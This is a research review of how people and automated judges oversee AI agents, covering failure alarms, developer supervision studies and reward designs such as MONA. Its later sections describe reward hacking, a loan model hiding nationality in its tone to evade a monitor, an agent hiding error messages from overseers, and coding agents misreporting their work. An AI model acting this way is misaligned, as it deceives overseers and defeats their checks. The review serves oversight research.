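If some attempts have a 70% chance of success and the others have a 30% chance, even perfect judgement scores only 0.70. A low score early in a run can therefore mean that the attempts' chances of success haven't diverged much yet.

How much outcomes vary between attempts at the same task depends on the agent. Shi and Assunção estimate that differences between attempts by the same model at the same task account for 42% of the variation in outcomes for two older Llama models. For the four more recent combinations of model and framework that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the figure is 18% to 29%. Some of the variation between attempts may arise only in the last few steps.

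### How good an alarm has to be

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested when stopping early helps by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with the goal of solving as many of 250 tasks as possible. Their best strategies favored tasks that seemed likely to succeed relative to the tokens they would use, based partly on how another model had done on them. When they added an early alarm that stopped attempts after five turns, the strategies solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

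They then simulated alarms of different quality. Stopping attempts after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real alarms scored between 0.50 and 0.55. By the formula above, an alarm could reach 0.84 only if, after five turns, half of the attempts had at least an 84% chance of success and the others at most 16%. The attempts' chances are unlikely to differ that much after five turns, because in Shen and colleagues' failed runs the largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through.

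These thresholds depend heavily on the setting. With the OpenHands runs, even a perfect alarm did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a strategy that already favours easy tasks leads to few hopeless attempts. The calculation also assumes there is always another task to work on. Someone overseeing a single important project can't move the budget to an easier task, and has to choose between continuing, restarting and stepping in.

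Restarting uses extra tokens because the new attempt has to repeat the early work. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, an attempt with a 75,000-token budget is stopped after 20,000 tokens. The replacement has to do the whole task with the remaining 55,000, while the original would have had the same number just to finish it. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. Restarting after an alarm did better than restarting at random, by up to 1.98 percentage points, but nearly all of this gain came from interrupting fewer attempts at easy tasks. Choosing which attempts to restart within a task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

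The best evidence for early alarms comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Its predictor's training data included pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, taken from similar stages, which should teach it to use signals other than the task's difficulty. It was also trained on how many of the relevant tests the code passed at each point. Alarms could sound only after 20 steps. On runs by Qwen3.6-27B, with mistaken stops limited to about 5% of successful runs, the alarm caught 30.5% of the failing runs and saved 20.4% of tokens. An alarm based only on the number of steps caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%.

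So the text of a run contains useful information beyond its length. But the results combine 100 different tasks, and the outcomes of new attempts after the alarms suggest that task difficulty still played a large part. With a looser limit, the alarm stopped about 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. New attempts succeeded in about 23 of the 114 cases and failed in about 22 of the 80, a net gain of one task, or 0.2 percentage points. Their success rate was therefore about 20% where the original run would have failed and about 72% where it would have succeeded. If bad luck alone had separated the two groups, those rates would have been similar.

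The alarm was more useful when the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old attempt's edits. The success rate then rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, while token use rose by 44%. The gain comes from a second attempt that can build on the first, so it doesn't require the alarm to identify exactly which attempts had gone wrong.

Correcting an agent without restarting it can make it fail more often. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several searches, this cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version. Another model, GLM-4.7, lost at most four points. The critic's test data was pooled from only 21 tasks,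 so its AUROC may largely reflect how hard each task was.

Vasudev and colleagues express the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld's simulated chores, the agent failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The break-even point is 82%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warnings raised success by 2.8 points. A person who explains what has gone wrong might achieve a much higher r than an automatic warning, but would still have to interrupt few enough good runs to come out ahead.

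### A fair test of human overseers

A study of human forecasts could easily repeat the mistake that inflated the software's scores, because an experienced programmer could recognise hard tasks from their descriptions without watching the agent work.

To measure what raters learn from the run, researchers need a successful and a failed attempt at the same task by the same agent. Fan and colleagues' 1,000 labelled runs can't supply such pairs, because each model attempted each task only once. Repeated attempts can. If an agent's chance of success is q, the probability that r attempts include both outcomes is

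1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

The chance that ten independent attempts include at least one success and one failure is 99.8% for a task the agent solves half the time and 65% for one it solves nine times in ten.

The researchers should cut both attempts after the same number of steps, while both agents are still working. Cutting each at half its length reveals when the run will end. A rater who sees 30 steps and knows they are half the run can tell that it lasted 60, and long runs often fail. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured this effect with a published predictor. It scored 0.630 when they cut runs at a quarter of their length, but 0.566 when they cut them at a fixed turn that showed about as much of the run. The final length alone scored 0.614.

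*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the measure this design needs, a within-task AUROC that compares attempts only at the same step. Hathidara trained small agents to state their confidence at every step. In two of three test environments, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did. When tasks and steps were matched, the agents' confidence mainly predicted which tasks they would fail, and was much less able to predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

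The simplest test with human raters would use one pair of attempts from each task. Raters would see the two partial runs separately, mixed in with others, and estimate each run's probability of success. A rater who knew only the task, the agent and the step would have a within-task AUROC of 0.50.

The number of tasks matters most, because further excerpts from the same two attempts share the same two outcomes. For an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 0.50 + x, the study needs roughly

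(2.8 × 0.5 / x)²

pairs. That is 196 pairs for a score of 0.60 and 784 for 0.55. Public data already contain enough. One of the agents in the probe experiment has 203 tasks with both outcomes, and the OpenHands set has 1,741. At a quarter of an hour per partial run, 196 pairs would take one rater about 100 hours, which several raters could share.

Matched pairs can't test calibration, because half of the attempts succeed by design. Testing calibration requires a second sample in which successes and failures occur at their natural rates. Raters could estimate the probability of success after reading only the task description, and again after reading the partial run. The improvement in their Brier score would show how much the partial run helped them predict the outcome.

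A poor result could mean either that the raters missed evidence or that the unfinished runs contained little. To find out which, the researchers could take a smaller set of pairs and let the agent continue many times from each cut, as Shen and colleagues did, to measure its probability of success. If the raters score 0.55 and the measured probabilities would score only 0.58, the runs contained little more evidence to find. If those probabilities would score 0.80, the raters missed evidence that training or better tools might help them find. The researchers could also run the test at steps 5, 10, 20 and 40 on one fixed set of attempts to find out when human judgement becomes useful. They would have to use tasks that take an agent minutes or hours, because nobody is likely to repeat a $100,000 run like the attack on HAWK often enough to collect both successes and failures.

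## Developers supervising coding agents

Many professional developers now supervise coding agents every day. *Looks Fine to Me* provides the most direct evidence on how well people notice an agent's mistakes. In a controlled experiment, researchers planted faults in an agent's code and counted how many people found them.

The 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two the code was wrong but passed the checks, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants had to get a passing result before handing over the work, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

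Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

The particular defect mattered even more than skill. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges and refunds but ignored the refunds, and nine of 12 people fixed it. In another, the code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room, and one of 12 people fixed it.

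Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they handed over the code with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 that it met every requirement. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the ones they didn't. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people used the scale differently.

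Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the other defects.

The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second. Here is how far participants got with the silent defects:

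| Stage | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People were already checking in the first round, but often by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To catch the refund error, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero. People produced the evidence in 35 cases but overlooked it in five, four of them in the first round.

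Between rounds, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. One said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may therefore come from participants realising that the experiment contained hidden faults. Developers at work also seldom get such prompt and complete feedback.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a failed check, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 cases, or 9%. The researchers suggest that a single success restored trust. But participants who hadn't yet seen a failed check in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so if the effect of the failure had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39% rather than fallen to 9%. The 11 cases came from only six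 people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

### From finished code to an unfinished run

All of these participants judged work that the agent presented as finished. Someone overseeing an unfinished task has to notice a fault and also estimate whether the agent will recover from it. The experiment tested only whether participants could notice faults.

Noticing a fault is probably harder partway through a task. The most useful check on the refund code was to run it with the right input, but a half-built program may not run. The overseer also has to know which requirement is at risk, and many participants didn't know this even with the full list of requirements and only one function to examine. But an overseer who watches the agent choose an approach can spot a misunderstanding before it becomes hard to find in the code.

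The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to agent runs. The researchers chose defects that would pass the checks, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. The finding about confidence probably applies better. If people's confidence barely distinguished good code from bad when they could run and test the code, their confidence is unlikely to be more accurate when they can test less.

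### How developers say they watch agents

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They gave these reasons for intervening:

| Reason | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
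| It changed more than the developer requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The two most common reasons usually require developers to judge where the work is leading. Developers can check the other three against the request or a list of forbidden actions, and a program could often do this for them.

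*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that 17 experienced developers interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did usually skimmed it. The developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or too many turns of conversation. One developer said that redirecting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

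The two studies may not conflict. A developer who occasionally glances at the screen could truthfully tick "watch and intervene" in a survey and describe the same habit as not monitoring in an hour-long interview. The interviews also took place a year before the survey, and 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers watched so little because they had already split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. The agent soon finished each piece, so developers could review a series of short, completed tasks, which avoids much of the difficulty of forecasting an unfinished run. This approach works only if the developer can divide the task correctly in advance, and pieces that work separately may still not fit together.

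Many developers want agents to stop at intermediate points. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 engineers in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. It also cites an experiment in which 81% of 48 participants preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

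But when an agent stops to ask for approval, the developer may approve without thinking about the request. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who review code carefully. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among other developers (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much they used agents. Approval logs would therefore make poor progress labels, because many approvals don't reflect any judgement of the step.

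Surveys and interviews can show which problems developers notice and what they want from an agent, but not how many problems they miss, since nobody can report a mistake they never saw. The 65% is the share of developers who named that reason for stepping in, not the share of interventions it caused, and it doesn't show that those developers were right to step in. Respondents may also answer carelessly. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 completed implausibly fast.

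### When developers interrupt

Session logs don't depend on developers' memories. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. They cite an earlier analysis of some of this data, in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions and pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. So developers seem to correct an agent mostly after the agent stops, which fits the interviews better than the survey.

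An AI model searched the sessions for breakdowns that had led the developer to object, and found 16,118. People checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the breakdowns and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. In 23% they had misreported their own work, much like the software teams whose status reports were too optimistic. Breakdowns became less common between 2024 and 2026, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

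Experienced users interrupt agents more, even though they also give them more freedom. According to The Decoder's account of a study by Anthropic, new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. That share is above 40% among people who have used it at least 750 times, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, and the interruption rate rises with experience from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be better at spotting trouble, but they may also interrupt more because they more often turn approvals off and so can't stop a bad action by refusing it.

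These rates also come mostly from short stretches of work. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns was over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. An average over all turns is therefore very weak evidence of how people supervise an agent that works for hours.

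None of these figures measures whether interrupting improved the result. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution for only 9.33% of breakdowns, and 91.49% of those resolutions followed an explicit correction by the user. The 9.33% is not a success rate for corrections, because a developer may fix the code by hand or close the session. Nor is the 91.49% evidence that corrections were necessary, because the researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer objected, which left out every case in which the agent noticed its own mistake first.

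Measuring the effect of an interruption requires knowing how the same run would have ended without it. Agent developers could find out by copying the workspace when the interruption occurs and letting the agent continue in the copy without human input. The user, or an independent reviewer who knows what the user wanted, would then compare the two results without knowing which came from the interrupted run.

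### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge an AI tool's effect even after the work is done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

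Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that took 71 minutes with AI would have taken about an hour without it, whereas the developers' estimate implies 89 minutes.

The developers had recorded the time for every task themselves, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. An overseer who steers a single agent run has the same problem. Outside experts did no better. Economists had predicted that AI would cut task time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

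The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that the developers used the agent interactively instead of leaving it to work alone, accepted less than 44% of the code it generated, and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code.

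METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut working time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. These estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR considers the data unreliable but thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

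People's own estimates have risen much faster than these measurements. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

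Some gains are probably large. METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they completed the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It calls this a soft upper bound on the real benefit. None of the newer studies repeats the comparison between the speedup developers believe they get and the speedup measured in a trial, so the size of their error with current agents is unknown.

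### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready

An overseer also has to decide what counts as success. Most of the coding studies described earlier measured it with automated tests, but a project's maintainers expect more than code that passes tests.

In August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from projects in its first trial to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers examined 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could accept none of them without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a typical task took a person from scratch. These are rough estimates by people who didn't maintain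 the projects.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. So a run with a 60% chance of passing the tests might have had only a 30% chance of producing code that maintainers would accept without changes. Many of the rejected patches may have needed only a round of feedback, which human contributors normally get and these agents didn't.

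The adjustment comes from a check on the maintainers. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before, without telling the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47. Some standards may have changed since, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, but a single expert's yes or no is evidently an unreliable way to judge even finished work.

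Maintainers also rated, from 0 to 100%, how much progress each patch had made towards something they would accept. Human-written patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. When METR counted a score above 80% as success, the agents' success rate was still only about half their pass rate on the automated tests, so small matters of taste don't explain all the failures.

Maintainers gave high progress ratings even to many human patches that they rejected. This suggests that the ratings are steadier than the decisions to accept or reject, but a person who gave every competent patch 90% would produce the same pattern. METR asked the maintainers how long it would take to write each patch from scratch, not how long it would take to finish it, so the study can't show whether a patch rated 80% complete was closer to acceptance than one rated 50%.

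## Training agents on judged progress instead of outcomes

If a maintainer rates a patch too highly, someone may merge it too early. An agent trained on such ratings also learns to write more patches like it. Developers may be tempted to train on judgements when tasks are long, because an attempt that takes days yields only one outcome to learn from. They could instead stop each attempt after an hour, ask people how likely it was to succeed, and reward the agent for raising their estimate.

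Suppose each step's reward is the change in the judged chance of success. If the judgements run 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the rewards are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, which add up to 0.2. The judgements in between always cancel, so

total reward = judged value at the cut − judged value at the start

Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so the agent gets the most reward by reaching whatever state looks best to the judges when the run stops.

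An agent might have two routes through a task that overseers initially give a 50% chance of success. Route A leads to a state that they rate at 70%, but the agent succeeds from there only 30% of the time. Route B leads to a state that they rate at 40%, but the agent succeeds from there 60% of the time. If the reward is the change in the overseers' estimate, route A earns +0.2 and route B earns −0.1. The agent learns to take route A and succeeds half as often as it could, while its rewards make training look successful.

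Random errors do less harm than errors that people share, because random errors average out when different people judge many attempts. The annotator in Shen and colleagues' study usually marked a mistake some time after the step that had done the damage. If other people do the same, training on their marks would discourage the visible error but not the harmful file search.

Finishing some of the attempts would expose the mistake. With twenty completed runs by each route, route B would have more successes about 97% of the time. But if a run costs $100,000, as the attack on HAWK did, those forty runs would cost $4 million.

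### When the real outcome still arrives

Judged progress is much safer as a supplement to the outcome than as a replacement for it. Adding it to the outcome reward is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. For this to hold, each extra reward must equal the change in some score of the state, and that score must end every run at the same value, usually zero. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that such rewards only add a constant to the total.

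Here are the two routes again, with a reward of 1 for real success:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in judgement up to the cut | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Total if the run stops there** | **+0.2** | **−0.1** |
| Score returns to zero at the end | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Average real outcome | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| **Total if the run finishes** | **−0.2** | **+0.1** |

When the run finishes, the agent in effect loses any excess reward the judges gave it. Bad judgements can still slow learning, because route A looks good until that correction arrives. The proof concerns the best possible policy, which limited training may not find.

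Rewarding the change in the score rather than its level also matters. Suppose an agent receives 0.9 for every step during which its program looks nearly finished, and 1 for finishing. Ten more steps of tidying earn it 9, so it has an incentive never to finish.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which treating means as ends even slightly can cause misalignment. An agent waits in an ordinary state for a chance to move on, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and earns a large reward at a goal, which sends it back to the start. If the wait averages 100 steps and the goal's reward is 100, an agent that always moves on when it can averages (100 − 1)/102, or 0.97, per step.

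Now suppose the training reward credits the intermediate state with 5, because people know it leads to the goal. Moving on seems to earn (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step, whereas staying there seems to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays forever and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little expected future reward into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

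### Picking the state that looks best

Even unbiased judges overrate the states that training selects. Suppose eight states are equally good, and people's ratings of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so the top-rated state is overrated by about 0.14 on average. This average rises to 0.25 with 100 states and 0.32 with 1,000.

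Choosing by rating still helps if some states really are better than others. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-rated of eight states will have a rating about 0.20 above average and a true value about 0.10 above average. A developer who trusts the ratings would therefore expect twice the actual improvement.

Reinforcement learning involves thousands of such choices. People can't judge millions of steps, so developers usually train a model to imitate human ratings and use its ratings to reward the agent. The model tends to make the same mistake whenever the agent returns to a state, so the agent can find the states that the model overrates most and keep going back. If people judged every attempt afresh, a state that got a lucky rating once would probably lose its advantage the next time.

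### MONA: approval in place of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, relies on overseers' foresight by design. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, each of which may look harmless. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it, so it also strengthens the early steps of a hack that later earns a high reward.

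MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts this link. It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent then gets no extra reward for preparing a hack if the hack later succeeds. The overseer can take weeks to make the estimate, commission research or open a prediction market, but must not look at what the action led to.

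Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the model never saw. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never caught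 this. Nationality did not affect the decisions of the model trained with MONA.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole, but could block a camera and score twice. In the published data, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

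None of these experiments used a person's foresight. A language model scored the tests, another monitored the loan summaries, and the researchers calculated the approval in the grid from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added larger random errors to this approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but some settings still worked without hacking. So MONA can work with imperfect approval, but the experiments don't show whether people could supply approval good enough for long tasks.

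If overseers prefer route A, MONA will train the agent to take route A, because its training signal leaves out the results that would show their mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of drawback. Their example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. They meant it for future agents whose strategies people can't understand and whose measured results people can't trust. MONA has least to offer when the measured outcome is reliable, as it is in the example of the two routes.

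One remedy for poor foresight would be to let a copy of the agent continue from each step and base the approval on how the copy does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, with a frozen model making the decision. The hack returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summary. A developer who used reruns like Shen and colleagues' to correct the approval would run the same risk.

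Overseers also have to know whether to judge an action by how useful it would be to them or to the agent. They could approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues consider this among the safest but most restrictive options, and they expect that overseers should often predict how useful the action will be to the agent instead, without watching what it does next. With either approach, the agent can still win approval for a single step that only looks useful.

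Heath tested using a trained model to give the approval. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether a run would end in the intended behaviour or in hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the reward. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs. An agent this bad at pushing a box has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and says longer training might lead to either competence or hacking.

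### What a preference between two clips expresses

Many developers show people two short segments of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better, rather than asking for a probability. To train on the answers, they have to assume what people base their preferences on. Most have assumed that people compare the total reward in each segment, known as the partial return. In a task that gives reward only for success, every segment that ends before the task succeeds has a partial return of zero, so under this assumption people should have no preference between any two of them.

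Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, or how far a segment falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the segment + V(end))

where V is the value of a state if the agent plays perfectly from there. If nothing pays until the end, a segment's regret is simply the fall in V. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another scrapes a wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the driving of the second.

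They tested both assumptions on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who watched pairs of short trips by a delivery van on a grid. The participants had learned the rules and driven the van themselves. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the trip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, which shows that they look ahead.

The regret model also predicted the choices slightly better. It gave the actual choices an average probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for a coin flip (geometric means, calculated from the reported losses). Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to see, so people's errors may explain some of the remaining unpredictability.

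Using regret means assuming that people know what perfect play would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption and add the future reward the person expects, even if that expectation is wrong, to the reward so far. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right, but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. This person prefers the robot to go left. A researcher who assumed the person's beliefs were correct would conclude that the person values the left edge for itself. Marklund and Van Roy estimate the person's goals and expectations separately, and in simulations they recovered the goals even when the expectations were wrong.

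Developers who ignore people's expectations about the future can end up rewarding an agent for how far along it is. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state and take the future into account, the standard method learns each state's expected future value as its reward. In their three-state example, this makes the agent stop just short of the goal. Learning the regret of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action, is less dangerous. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), an agent that treats negative regret as its reward still learns the best policy. The agent then earns nothing by staying in a promising state, because its expected future value doesn't rise.

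People's preferences also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a clumsy agent trained on that preference may drive off it. They simulated a similar choice on a grid with cliffs, where the agent made some of its moves at random. The table gives the agent's average score after training:

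| Share of random moves | Labeller assumes none | Labeller assumes the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Knowing the agent's weakness helped when the agent was clumsy but hurt when it was fairly reliable, so accurate beliefs about the agent don't always give the best training data.

In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another group a video of it crashing. Both groups then chose between fast and cautious driving in other clips. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more, but the effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from a third that saw no video. The analysis covers 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers how the current agent really behaves. This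 would also help anyone estimating the agent's chance of success.

### When overseers see only part of the work

Overseers often judge an agent from a log or summary instead of from everything it did. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the overseer. Suppose the installation fails half the time, and overseers rate a run at 0.1 when they see an error and 0.4 when they don't. Hiding errors then raises the average rating by 0.15 without making the installation more likely to succeed.

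Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to look better. For instance, an agent that could install a package quietly may produce a long, unwanted log so that the overseer doesn't suspect it of skipping the job. They prove that when training on this kind of feedback produces a policy other than the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of the two problems. The proof assumes that the same state always looks the same to the overseer.

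Making the overseer more sceptical doesn't solve both problems, because an overseer who is too trusting rewards hidden errors and one who is too suspicious rewards showing off. Training can sometimes correct for what the overseer couldn't see. This correction produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where the usual method failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. It requires knowing what the overseer believes about the hidden part, which is hard to find out for a workspace with thousands of files.

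*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how a partial view affects AI judges, using simulated customer-support runs, some with a single inserted fault. Four types of fault, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

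An agent trained on the reply-only judge would earn the same reward with or without the eligibility check, so even a slight bonus for speed would teach it to skip the check. A judge with a full view also misses some errors. Mohammadi also added invented promises to some replies, using four different sentences. The step-by-step judge always caught one of the sentences but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

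### Rating progress after the outcome is known

Some newer methods rate the steps of a run after it ends. One is RePro, introduced in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The agent estimates its progress as a percentage at every step. Once it knows the outcome, it rereads the whole run and rates every step again. The training reward is based on the step-to-step change in the second set of ratings, the real outcome, and the agreement between the two sets.

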